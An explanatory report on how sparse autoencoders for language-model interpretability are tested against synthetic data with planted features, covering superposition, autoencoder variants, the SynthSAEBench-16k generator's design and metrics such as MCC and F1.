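# Evaluating sparse autoencoders against synthetic ground-truth data

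## What is a sparse autoencoder, and why test it on invented data?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can look at one at a time. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside a network to work out how it produces its outputs. The method spread quickly after 2023. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) described an SAE with 16 million hidden units for OpenAI's GPT-4.

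However, nobody has a list of the parts a language model uses, so the thousands or millions of candidates an autoencoder produces can't be checked against one. Some researchers therefore invent the data. They choose the parts, mix them into artificial activity, train an autoencoder on the mixture alone, and check whether it recovers the original parts.

### Features, directions and superposition

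A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the activation vector. The list has 768 entries in the small model Pythia-160M and 2,304 in Google's Gemma-2-2B, two models often used in this research. A single entry tends to respond to several unrelated things, rather than to just one, such as text about dogs. This is called polysemanticity, and Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) gave it as a reason for trying sparse autoencoders on language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

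The usual way out is to look for directions in the space of activation vectors rather than for single entries. A feature, in this sense, is a direction that researchers assume to stand for one thing the network represents. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent concepts as such directions, and that the directions simply add together. In symbols:

a ≈ c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₙdₙ

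Here a is the activation vector, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and cᵢ is how strongly feature i is active on this token (usually zero). Only this addition is linear. Elhage, Hume and colleagues point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that the features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, so deciding whether "dog" applies to a passage can take arbitrarily complicated computation.

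*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that directions are the best description of every concept, from a weak version, that they suit only some concepts. The weak version has decent support. Simple classifiers can read many concepts off a single direction, and adding a direction to a model's activations can change its behaviour in the expected way. The strong version faces a fair number of counterexamples, and Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation. This matters for the rest of the report because the standard synthetic data are built on the assumption that the linear picture is correct.

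In the formula, n can be larger than the number of entries in a. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, so that their directions overlap. A 768-dimensional space can hold at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. The overlaps do little harm if few features are active at once.

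The smallest example has three features in two dimensions. Spread three directions evenly around a circle:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose feature 1 is active with strength 2, feature 2 with strength 1, and feature 3 not at all. The activation vector is then

a = 2·d₁ + 1·d₂ = (1.5, 0.87)

We can try to recover the strengths from a without knowing how it was made. The natural first attempt is to project a onto each direction (multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products). This gives 1.5, 0 and −1.5, but the correct strengths are 2, 1 and 0. The errors come from the interference that superposition causes. For example, feature 2 gets 0 because feature 1 points partly away from it and, at these strengths, cancels it exactly.

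Solving the equation exactly doesn't identify the true strengths either, since there are two equations and three unknowns. Strengths of 3, 2 and 1 give the same vector, and so do 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5. We can identify the true answer because it uses the fewest features, provided that strengths cannot be negative (otherwise 1, 0 and −1 would do just as well). Recovery therefore depends on sparsity, the assumption that few features are active on any one sample. The three directions were given in this example, but a sparse autoencoder has to find those too, using only a large set of activation vectors.

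Superposition in language models is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can have other causes, and that methods like sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. The word "feature" also has no agreed definition. Elhage and colleagues consider three: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, or any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They tentatively prefer the last. Most people would agree that "cat" and "car" are features and that "cat plus car" is a mixture of two, but it is hard to explain why. Synthetic data avoids this problem because the experimenter chooses the features.

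### Encoder, decoder and loss

A basic sparse autoencoder consists of two equations:

f = σ(Ea + s)

â = Df + b

The first equation is the encoder. It multiplies the activation vector a by a matrix E, adds a list of offsets s, and applies a function σ, which in the simplest case replaces negative numbers with zero (a ReLU). The result f has one number for each hidden unit, or latent, and most of those numbers should be zero. The second equation is the decoder, which builds a reconstruction â of the original vector. Each latent has one column of the matrix D, called its decoder direction, which is the autoencoder's estimate of a feature. The columns together make up the learned dictionary. The last term, b, is a constant offset. There are normally many more latents than dimensions in the activation vector. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses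 32 times as many, or 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B.

Training adjusts E, D, s and b to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ·S(f) + α·(auxiliary term)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, S(f), grows as the latents become more active, and λ sets its weight relative to the reconstruction error. The optional auxiliary term is meant to revive dead latents, which have stopped firing altogether. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without preventive measures, compared with 7% in their largest autoencoder with them.

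Researchers also usually fix the length of each decoder direction at one. Otherwise, an autoencoder could reduce its sparsity penalty without changing its reconstruction, by shrinking every number in f and lengthening every direction in D to match.

No term in this loss rewards finding the right features. Researchers hope that an autoencoder that reconstructs activations well from only a few latents will learn the right directions as a by-product. Korznikov and colleagues call this a fundamental premise of the method, and researchers can test it with synthetic data.

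The obvious choice for S(f) would be a plain count of the active latents. Averaged over samples, that count is called L0. But nudging a latent's value slightly almost never changes the count, so gradient descent, the training method, gets no signal from it. The main variants get round this in different ways:

- L1 autoencoders, the original kind, penalise the sum of the latents' values. This is easy to train but pulls every value towards zero. If the correct value is 2 and λ is 1, an output of 2 costs 2 in penalty, while an output of 1.5 costs 0.25 in error plus 1.5 in penalty, so training settles on 1.5.
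- TopK autoencoders, which Gao and colleagues scaled up, have no penalty. They keep the k largest latents on each sample and set the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK autoencoders, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda's *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), spend the same budget across a whole batch of samples. A complicated sample can then use more latents than a simple one.
- JumpReLU autoencoders learn a separate threshold for every latent. Below the threshold the latent outputs zero, and above it the full value passes through. A penalty with its own λ still controls how sparse the result is.
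- Matryoshka autoencoders, named after the Russian dolls, add up several losses: one using only the first few latents, one using a longer run of them, and so on up to the full set. Each run has to reconstruct the activations alone, which pushes general features into the early latents. The sparsity itself comes from another rule, often BatchTopK.
- Matching Pursuit autoencoders do without a separate encoder. They pick the latent whose direction fits the activation vector best, subtract its contribution, and repeat on the remainder for k rounds. In the example above, with the right directions in hand, the first round assigns 1.5 to feature 1 and the second 0.75 to feature 2, and later rounds close in on 2 and 1.

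### Judging an autoencoder without an answer key

Which of these is best? On a language model there is no direct way to tell, so researchers rely on stand-ins.

Reconstruction is the easiest to measure. One common score is explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that â reproduces. Another is how much worse the model predicts text when the reconstructed activations replace its own. This second score depends heavily on the baseline. Measured against the damage from setting the activations to zero, the 16-million-latent autoencoder for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss. Gao and colleagues thought this figure was flattering, because zeroing the activations is so destructive that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. By their preferred measure, GPT-4 running on the reconstructions predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

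An autoencoder could reconstruct activation vectors perfectly and still contain no information about how they are built up. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, an infinitely wide autoencoder with one latent active at a time, which could reconstruct every possible activation vector exactly by keeping a separate direction for each.

A second kind of stand-in starts from concepts people already have. Researchers take labelled text, such as positive and negative reviews, and check whether some latent separates the two classes. A simple classifier trained with labels for this purpose is called a probe. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 such datasets. They concede that the test relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural, and a model may well use features no one has thought to label.

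Automated descriptions are another way to evaluate latents. A language model reads passages on which a latent fires, writes a description, and uses it to predict where else the latent will fire. Broad descriptions can score too well. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", where an explanation that covered every "stop" still got a high score.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gathered tests like these into a standard set of eight metrics, which cover concept detection, interpretability, reconstruction, and how well the latents keep separate concepts apart. Across more than 200 autoencoders of seven kinds, better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably come with better scores on the other tests. Matryoshka autoencoders, for instance, were slightly worse at reconstruction but clearly better at keeping concepts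 apart. These results are a reason not to rely on a single metric, but they don't establish which of the eight, if any, tracks the model's true features. The scores also vary a good deal between training runs.

Synthetic data remove the need for stand-ins because the experimenter knows the ground truth, meaning every planted direction and which features fired on each sample, and can compare the latents with both. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes this as a lower-bound test, because an autoencoder that fails on data where the linear representation hypothesis holds by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. Passing is much weaker evidence that an autoencoder will work on a real model, since it shows only that the autoencoder can handle one kind of invented data, which may differ from a language model's activations.

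### From signal processing to a shared benchmark

Generating data from a known set of patterns, called a dictionary, and then trying to recover that dictionary is an older idea than the language models it is now used to study. Sparse autoencoders developed from sparse coding, which began in neuroscience and signal processing, where researchers wanted to describe images and sounds as sums of a few basic patterns. That work raised the question of when a dictionary learned from data matches the one that generated the data.

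In *Dictionary Identification*, Gribonval and Schnass (2009) made the recovery problem precise. The data are Y = ΦX, where Φ is an unknown dictionary and X holds the sparse strengths. Given only Y, they search for the dictionary that minimizes the sum of the absolute strengths, and ask when this recovers Φ. The order and signs of the directions cannot be recovered, because swapping two directions along with their strengths leaves Y unchanged, as does flipping the signs of a direction and its strengths. "Recovery" therefore always means recovery up to order and sign, and anyone scoring an autoencoder has to match latents to features first.

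Gribonval and Schnass used a Bernoulli-Gaussian model, in which each feature is active with a fixed probability and the strength of an active feature is drawn from a bell curve. They proved that if the K planted directions overlap little, a number of samples proportional to K log K is typically enough to make the planted dictionary a local minimum, meaning that no small change to it improves the score. However, the theorem covers only dictionaries with as many directions as dimensions, so there is no superposition, and a search is only sure to reach this minimum if it starts close enough. In their two-dimensional experiments, the planted dictionary was typically the only minimum. Errors were rare when the overlap between the directions was below a limit, which fell as features became active more often.

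*Toy Models of Superposition* brought invented features to the study of neural networks, for a different purpose. Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. So ordinary training can produce superposition, though they cautioned that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

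Three months later, in December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge at Conjecture posted an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They generated data from 512 random directions planted in a 256-dimensional space, with about five active in each sample. They made some directions active more often than others, and some likely to be active together. An L1 autoencoder trained on this data recovered nearly all of the planted directions, as long as λ was in a suitable range and the dictionary had at least 512 entries. The researchers had thought it quite possible that the autoencoder would instead find directions that were good for reconstruction but had little to do with the planted ones.

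The same Conjecture report contains the first sign of trouble with real models. On a language model with 31 million parameters, the average similarity between dictionaries of different sizes never rose above about 0.4, whereas well-chosen dictionaries had been very similar on the toy data. The report lists several possible reasons, including autoencoders that were too small or undertrained, noise in real activations, and real features having no single consistent direction. It also acknowledges that having twice as many features as dimensions is a very limited amount of superposition. Sharkey later considered undertraining the most likely reason, and went on to supervise the work of Cunningham and colleagues on language models.

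Researchers then built many small datasets, each designed to produce a failure they suspected. Some used hierarchies, in which a specific feature fires only when a general one does, to study absorption. In absorption, the latent for the specific feature takes over part of the general feature, so the general latent sometimes fails to fire when it should. Others used correlated features to study hedging, where an autoencoder with too few latents mixes correlated features into one latent. These experiments showed that a failure could happen, but they were poor for comparing architectures because each paper used its own small dataset. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point to experiments with fewer than ten features. Korznikov and colleagues add that earlier tests typically had only about twice as many features as dimensions, which makes recovery easier than it is likely to be in practice. Their own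 data have 3,200 features in 100 dimensions.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released SynthSAEBench-16k in 2026 and proposed it as a common benchmark. Its data contains 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions, with correlations and hierarchies among them. Everyone who uses it trains on the same planted features, so scores can be compared across papers.

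## How is synthetic data with known features made?

The program behind SynthSAEBench-16k takes the linear representation hypothesis literally. It builds every artificial activation vector as a sum of planted directions dᵢ with strengths cᵢ, plus a constant offset b:

a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₙdₙ + b

The program fixes the features' directions, firing rates and relationships once, then draws new strengths for every sample, most of them zero. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started from the Bernoulli-Gaussian model that Gribonval and Schnass had used, in which features fire independently, and added complications they expected real features to have.

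### Directions

To make a direction in m dimensions, the program draws m numbers from a normal distribution centred on zero and scales the resulting vector to length one. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. The cosine between two of them (0 if they are perpendicular, 1 or −1 if they lie along the same line) is typically around 1/√m, or 0.036 in 768 dimensions.

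However, a feature with 16,383 neighbours will overlap a good deal more with the closest of them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore measure superposition by finding each feature's largest absolute cosine with any other feature, and averaging over all the features:

ρ = (1/n) · Σᵢ maxⱼ≠ᵢ |dᵢ · dⱼ|

If all the directions are perpendicular, ρ is 0. In the earlier example, each pair of the three directions around the circle has a cosine of −0.5, so ρ is 0.5. For SynthSAEBench-16k, ρ is about 0.15.

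For n random directions in m dimensions, ρ is roughly √(2 ln n / m). (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give this formula without the 2, which would produce 0.11 instead of the 0.15 they report.) Because ρ depends only on the logarithm of n, the number of features has little effect. Planting a hundred times as many features in 768 dimensions would raise ρ from 0.15 to about 0.18, while cutting the dimensions to a quarter would roughly double it. The weak dependence on n is useful because nobody knows how many features a language model has. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider 0.15 a reasonable baseline because a billion random features would overlap about that much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

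The program can also push the directions further apart by using gradient descent to reduce the sum of the squared cosines between them. SynthSAEBench-16k does this for 100 small steps, which makes little difference at its size because random directions are already about as well separated as they can be.

### Firing rates

In natural data, a few concepts are very common and most are rare. The generator imitates this with a Zipfian distribution, which makes the firing probability of the i-th most common feature proportional to i^(−α). SynthSAEBench-16k uses α = 0.5 and rescales the probabilities to run from 40% for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest. If the rescaling is linear, feature 100 fires about 3.8% of the time and feature 4,096 about 0.36%.

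Very common features can dominate the reconstruction error, and rare ones are hard to learn. But a feature with a firing rate of 0.0005 would still fire about 100,000 times in the 200 million samples that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use for training.

### Correlated firing

If features were independent, the program could flip a biased coin for each one. To make some pairs fire together more often than chance, it instead draws a number gᵢ for every feature from a standard bell curve, with correlations between the numbers. Feature i fires if gᵢ is above its threshold:

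τᵢ = Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the feature's firing probability, and Φ⁻¹(q) is the point on the standard bell curve with a fraction q of the area to its left. The threshold is about 0.25 for a feature with probability 0.4 and about 3.29 for one with probability 0.0005. Each gᵢ on its own still follows the standard bell curve, so the correlations change which features fire together without changing how often each one fires. Statisticians call this method a Gaussian copula.

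A complete table of correlations between 16,384 features would have 268 million entries. The generator gets by with 25 weights per feature. For each sample it draws 25 shared random numbers, ε₁ to ε₂₅, and computes

gᵢ = Fᵢ₁ε₁ + … + Fᵢ₂₅ε₂₅ + √δᵢ · ηᵢ

where the F's are feature i's weights, ηᵢ is random noise that belongs to feature i alone, and δᵢ is whatever amount of noise brings the variance of gᵢ to one. Features with similar weights tend to fire together, and features with opposite weights tend to avoid each other.

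The program also draws the weights at random, from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, which makes the correlations rather weak. The correlation between two g's is a sum of 25 products of these weights, so it is as likely to be negative as positive and has a typical size of 0.05. Two independent features that each fire on 20% of samples would fire together on 4% of them, and a correlation of 0.05 raises that only to 4.4%. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that superposition and hierarchy outweigh the effect of these correlations.

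### Strengths

A feature that fires gets a strength from its own bell curve, with negative values replaced by zero:

cᵢ = ReLU(μᵢ + σᵢεᵢ)

In this formula, εᵢ is a fresh random number, again drawn from a standard bell curve. In SynthSAEBench-16k, the mean μᵢ falls from 5.0 for the most common feature to 4.0 for the rarest. The spread σᵢ varies by feature and is usually between 0 and 1.5. A feature with mean 5 and spread 0.5 fires at 4.4 when εᵢ = −1.2. Negative values almost never occur at these settings.

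The spread in firing strengths adds realism, but it also affects what the autoencoder can learn. If two features each fired at a fixed strength, they would add the same vector to the activation whenever they fired together, and a single latent could reproduce it perfectly. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a post about a much smaller toy model, varies the strengths to avoid this kind of problem. It explains that without variation the autoencoder would show absorption, which the experiment was not meant to study.

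### Hierarchy

The generator arranges features in trees to imitate relationships such as a golden retriever being a dog and a dog being an animal. A child feature can be active only when its parent is. After drawing all the strengths, the generator works down each tree from the root and sets a child's strength to zero if its parent is inactive, so everything below an inactive feature is inactive too.

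Siblings can also exclude each other, since one animal can't be both a golden retriever and a poodle. If several siblings are due to fire, the program keeps one at random and switches the others off. (The features are just numbered directions, so names like "dog" are only there to help people follow the design.)

Finally, the program scales a child's strength by how strongly its parent is firing:

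new strength of child = old strength of child × (strength of parent / parent's mean strength)

If "dog" has a mean strength of 5 and fires at 6, a "golden retriever" strength of 4.5 is multiplied by 6/5 to give 5.4. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reason that a dog breed should be more active when "dog" is unusually active.

SynthSAEBench-16k has 128 trees of features. Each root has four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. Only one feature in a group of siblings can be active at a time, so the active features in a tree always form a single path down from the root. Each tree has 85 features, which makes 10,880 in total. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) gives the same total, but the original paper gives 10,884, apparently by mistake. The other 5,504 features are outside the hierarchy.

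### Keeping the children's rates on target

On their own, these rules would make children fire less often than their assigned rates. For example, a child with a target rate of 0.05 and a parent with a rate of 0.2 would fire on only 0.05 × 0.2 = 1% of samples if the generator sampled it at 0.05 and then switched it off whenever the parent was inactive. The generator therefore divides the child's rate by the parent's and samples the child at 0.05 / 0.2 = 0.25. The child then passes its threshold on a quarter of the samples where the parent is active, which is 5% of all samples. Grandchildren need no correction for their grandparents, because the parent's rate has already been corrected.

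A second factor compensates for exclusive siblings:

1 + (sum of the other siblings' target rates) / (parent's rate)

If our child has three siblings with the same target, this is 1 + 0.15/0.2 = 1.75, so the program samples each of the four at 0.25 × 1.75 ≈ 0.44. When the parent is active, at least one of them passes its threshold 90% of the time. Each is the one kept active in a quarter of those cases, so its overall rate is 0.045. Without the second factor it would be 0.034, so the correction clearly helps but still falls short of 0.05. Reaching 0.05 would require one of the four to fire every time the parent did.

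The generator's documentation, Decode Research's *Training SAEs on Synthetic Data*, warns that in other cases the target rate cannot be reached at all. The effect on SynthSAEBench-16k is large. With the linear rescaling above, the target rates of all 16,384 features add up to about 59 active features per sample, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report an L0 of 34.

Exclusive siblings explain most of this gap. An active parent can have at most one active child, so no level of the trees can contain more active features than the level above it. The roots contribute about 8.2 active features per sample, which limits the four levels together to about 33. The features outside the trees add about 4.5, for a maximum of about 37. The great-grandchildren are affected most, because their target firing rates add up to about 20 active features per sample, and on average they fire at no more than 40% of the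 intended rate. Counting a feature's firings in generated samples is a better way to find its firing rate in SynthSAEBench-16k than reading the configuration, which can be far off.

### One sample from start to finish

To combine the steps, we reuse the three directions from the earlier example: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). Feature 1 is a parent with rate 0.4 and mean strength 5, and features 2 and 3 are its exclusive children.

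Suppose the program draws g₁ = 0.9. This is above the threshold of 0.25, so feature 1 fires. Both children pass their thresholds as well, and the program picks feature 2 at random and switches feature 3 off. It has drawn a strength of 6 for feature 1 and 4 for feature 2. Since the parent is at 1.2 times its mean, the child's strength goes up to 4.8. Leaving out the constant offset, the activation vector is

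a = 6·d₁ + 4.8·d₂ = (3.6, 4.18)

The autoencoder gets only the pair (3.6, 4.18). The experimenter keeps the three directions and the strengths 6, 4.8 and 0 as the answer key.

### The standard configuration, and where its values come from

| Setting | SynthSAEBench-16k | What it imitates | Basis for the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 768 | Length of the list of activations | Same as Pythia-160M |
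| Features | 16,384 | More concepts than dimensions | Compromise with computing speed |
| Superposition ρ | About 0.15 | Overlap between directions | Follows from the two rows above; judged reasonable |
| Firing rates | 0.4 down to 0.0005, exponent 0.5 | A few common concepts, many rare ones | Shape from studies of natural data; numbers chosen |
| Correlations | 25 shared factors, scale 0.1 | Concepts that occur together | Guess |
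| Mean strengths | 5.0 down to 4.0 | Typical size of a feature's contribution | Chosen; resulting vectors match Pythia-160M in length |
| Spread of strengths | Absolute value of a draw with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5 | Features that vary by different amounts | Guess |
| Hierarchy | 128 trees, four children per parent, three levels below the root | General and specific concepts | Guess |
| Exclusive siblings | All | Alternatives such as dog breeds | Guess |
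| Constant offset | Length 10 | Activations whose average is not zero | Guess |
| L0 | About 34 | Few concepts active at once | Consequence of the other settings |

Measurements of a real model support few of the values in the table. The number of dimensions comes from Pythia-160M, and the artificial vectors have an average length of 28 with a standard deviation of 5, close to what that model produces at layer 10. But very different sets of features could produce vectors of the same length, so the match is little evidence that the other values are realistic. The number of features was chosen partly for convenience. On one Nvidia H100 processor, the program generates 300,000 samples per second with 16,384 features, but only 7,000 with a million.

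Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they don't know how to set the number of features, the correlations, the hierarchy or the superposition. They worry even more about "unknown unknowns", properties of real networks that no one has thought to include. The guesses seem hard to replace with measurements. For example, we could train an autoencoder on a language model and copy its latents' firing rates into the generator, but this would assume that the latents are the true features, which is in doubt.

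Wrong guesses about the settings probably matter less for comparing autoencoders than for judging how good any one of them is. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied several settings, the scores changed but the broad ranking of architectures stayed much the same. They also intentionally designed the benchmark to be difficult for autoencoders, according to *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, so it is not meant to be typical.

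Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend giving the autoencoder 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of planted features, because they expect autoencoders for language models to have fewer latents than there are true features. The 4,096 most common features account for about 25 of the 34 active in an average sample, so even an autoencoder that learned all of them perfectly would have no latent for the other nine or so.

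The width also affects which features get tested. The generator fills the trees in order of frequency, starting with the roots, so the first 4,096 features consist of every root, child and grandchild, plus 1,408 of the great-grandchildren. They include none of the 5,504 features outside the trees. If an autoencoder learns roughly the most common features, as Chanin assumes, the benchmark mostly tests how well it handles hierarchy.

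### Simpler designs

Most other generators leave out much of this complexity, often on purpose. The simplest have no superposition. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, and later 50 in 100 dimensions. Because the directions are perpendicular, projecting the activation vector onto each one gives exactly the right strength for that feature, so interference can't explain an autoencoder's errors. In the smaller model, every feature fires 40% of the time, and the only correlations are between the first feature and each of the other four. If the autoencoder mixes features, it is easy to check whether the mixtures follow that pattern.

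Other designs have superposition but no relationships between features. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 100 random directions in 50 dimensions, with exactly five active on each sample, and adds a constant to a single entry of every activation vector. This imitates the outlier entries found in real models, and experimenters can vary the constant while keeping everything else the same.

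In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) present the Linear Representation Bench alongside theorems about autoencoders. Its data exactly satisfy the theorems' assumptions about features. The 1,000 features fire independently, each on 1% of samples. Tang and colleagues adjust the feature directions until no two have a cosine above 0.1, but they allow cosines below −0.1.

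Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. The features have random directions and fire independently, with strengths that cluster around 1. In one version, every feature fires with a probability of 0.625%. In the other, the probabilities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from about 6% to about three in a million, to imitate the long tail of rare features reported for real models. Both versions have an average of 20 active features, and the autoencoders get 3,200 latents, one for each feature.

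| Design | Features | Dimensions | Overlap ρ | Active per sample | Relationships between features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, SynthSAEBench-16k | 16,384 | 768 | 0.15 | 34 | Trees, exclusive siblings, weak correlations |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 100 | About 0.36 | 20 | None |
| Tang and colleagues | 1,000 | 768 | No cosine above +0.1 | 10 | None |
| *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* | 100 | 50 | About 0.38 | Exactly 5 | None, apart from the fixed number active |
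| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, larger orthogonal model | 50 | 100 | 0 | 11 | Random correlations |

The two approximate values of ρ are what random directions would give at those sizes. The number of features per dimension seems to be a poor guide to how hard a dataset is. Korznikov and colleagues chose 32 features per dimension because autoencoders for language models often have that many latents per dimension. SynthSAEBench-16k has 21, but its features overlap less than half as much. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, 32 random features per dimension would give a ρ of only about 0.09. So if a language model's features were arranged at random, the 100-dimensional data would be much harder than the model's activations, and an autoencoder that failed on that data might still do well on a model with the same ratio.

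Researchers can't use data with independent features to study absorption or hedging. SynthSAEBench-16k can produce both, but it combines so many complications that it is harder to tell which one caused a given failure. Researchers can find out by changing one setting at a time, for example by removing the trees while keeping the directions and strengths the same.

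## How is recovery of the planted features scored?

Some scores compare the autoencoder's decoder directions with the planted directions, and others compare which latents fire with the record of which features fired. Explained variance uses neither the planted directions nor that record.

### Explained variance

Explained variance compares the autoencoder's reconstruction error with the error of a very lazy guess:

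explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖a − â‖²) / (average of ‖a − ā‖²)

Here ā is the average activation vector. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an autoencoder that outputs ā for every sample scores 0, so reproducing the constant offset earns no credit. The score can be negative. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports −0.38 for a ReLU autoencoder trained on synthetic data with very uneven firing rates.

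A high score doesn't show that the autoencoder found the right features. Different combinations of strengths can produce the same vector, as in the example with three directions around a circle, and the directions can be wrong too. One autoencoder that Korznikov and colleagues trained scored about 0.67, although only 3 of the 3,200 planted features had a latent pointing in nearly the same direction.

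An autoencoder with fewer latents than there are planted features has to leave some out even if every latent is perfect, so a score below 1 does not show that the learned features are wrong.

### From cosines to a single score

Researchers compare a latent's decoder vector, wⱼ, with a planted direction, dᵢ, by taking the cosine between them. The squared cosine is the share of the decoder vector's squared length that lies along the planted direction. A cosine of 0.95 means a share of about 90%, and a cosine of 0.8 means 64%.

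On SynthSAEBench-16k, 4,096 latents and 16,384 features give 67 million cosines, and there are several ways to boil these down to one number. Suppose an autoencoder with three latents has the following cosines with three planted features:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Latent 2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Latent 3 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

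The simplest method averages each latent's best match score: (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.80) / 3 = 0.88. This score is high even though latents 1 and 2 both recover feature 1 and no latent recovers feature 2.

MCC, the mean correlation coefficient, avoids this by allowing each feature to be used only once. In the version Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use, the formula is

MCC = (1 / min(L, N)) · Σ |wⱼ · dᵢ|

where L is the number of latents, N is the number of features, and the sum runs over the matched pairs. The matching is the one that makes the sum as large as possible. With three latents there are only six possible matchings, and the best one pairs each latent with the feature of the same number. This gives (0.95 + 0.30 + 0.80) / 3 = 0.68. With thousands of latents nobody could try every matching, but a standard method called the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without doing so.

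Korznikov and colleagues start from the features instead, as the Conjecture report had done. For each feature they take the highest cosine with any latent:

recovery of dᵢ = maxⱼ cos(dᵢ, wⱼ)

In the example, the three values are 0.95, 0.30 and 0.80. Their average is also 0.68, because each feature has a different nearest latent. But one latent can be the nearest for several features. A latent halfway between two perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so this measure would give both features 0.71, while MCC would count the latent once.

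Korznikov and colleagues also report how many features have a cosine above 0.8. In our example, only feature 1 passes, since feature 3 has a cosine of exactly 0.8. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, but the count helps distinguish between cases with the same average. An average of 0.7 could come from latents that are all mediocre, or from a mixture of excellent and useless ones.

Uniqueness measures duplication directly. It is the number of different features that appear among the latents' best matches, divided by the number of latents. In the example, the best matches are features 1, 1 and 3, so uniqueness is two thirds.

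Choi and colleagues find duplicate latents by grouping those whose directions are all close to one another. They found that duplicates can distort one-to-one matching when there are no known features to compare against. To measure agreement between two training runs on a real model, they match the latents of one run with those of the other. In one variant of their method, trained on the image model CLIP, removing near-duplicates lowered the agreement from 0.85 to 0.78. Duplicates had raised the score because a feature with several copies in both runs produced several good pairs. Duplicates lower the score when latents are matched to a planted dictionary, because the dictionary contains each feature only once.

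### What MCC leaves out

MCC averages over matched pairs of latents and features, with as many pairs as there are latents or features, whichever is fewer. On SynthSAEBench-16k that means 4,096 pairs, and the 12,288 features left over don't lower the score. An autoencoder that perfectly learned the 4,096 rarest features would score 1, the same as one that perfectly learned the 4,096 most common.

The absolute value in the formula also makes the score a little generous, because a latent pointing exactly away from a feature gets a perfect score. That made sense for Gribonval and Schnass, because their feature strengths could be negative. In SynthSAEBench-16k, neither the feature strengths nor the outputs of a ReLU latent can be negative, so a latent pointing the wrong way couldn't represent its feature at all. Korznikov and colleagues keep the sign instead of taking the absolute value.

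A bigger omission is that MCC ignores the encoder. Suppose we shuffle a good autoencoder's decoder directions among its latents. The latents would still fire at the right times, but they would add the wrong vectors and ruin the reconstruction. MCC wouldn't change, because the set of directions would be the same.

### Do the latents fire at the right times?

To test the encoder, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat each latent as a detector for the feature whose direction it matches best. The latent counts as firing whenever its output is above zero. Three scores follow:

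- Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature was really active.
- Recall is the share of the feature's firings that the latent caught.
- F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 10,000 samples. Its latent fires on 150 samples, and the feature is active on 90 of those. Precision is 90/150 = 0.6, recall is 90/100 = 0.9, and F1 is 0.72. F1 is a better score than plain accuracy for rare features, because this latent would be 99.3% accurate (70 mistakes in 10,000 samples), but a latent that never fired would also be 99% accurate.

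Precision and recall also help tell failures apart. Absorption mainly lowers recall. If the "dog" latent fires on every dog except golden retrievers, which make up a quarter of all dogs, its recall is 0.75, and even with perfect precision its F1 is 0.86. Hedging tends to lower precision, because a latent that mixes two features may fire when only the other one is active.

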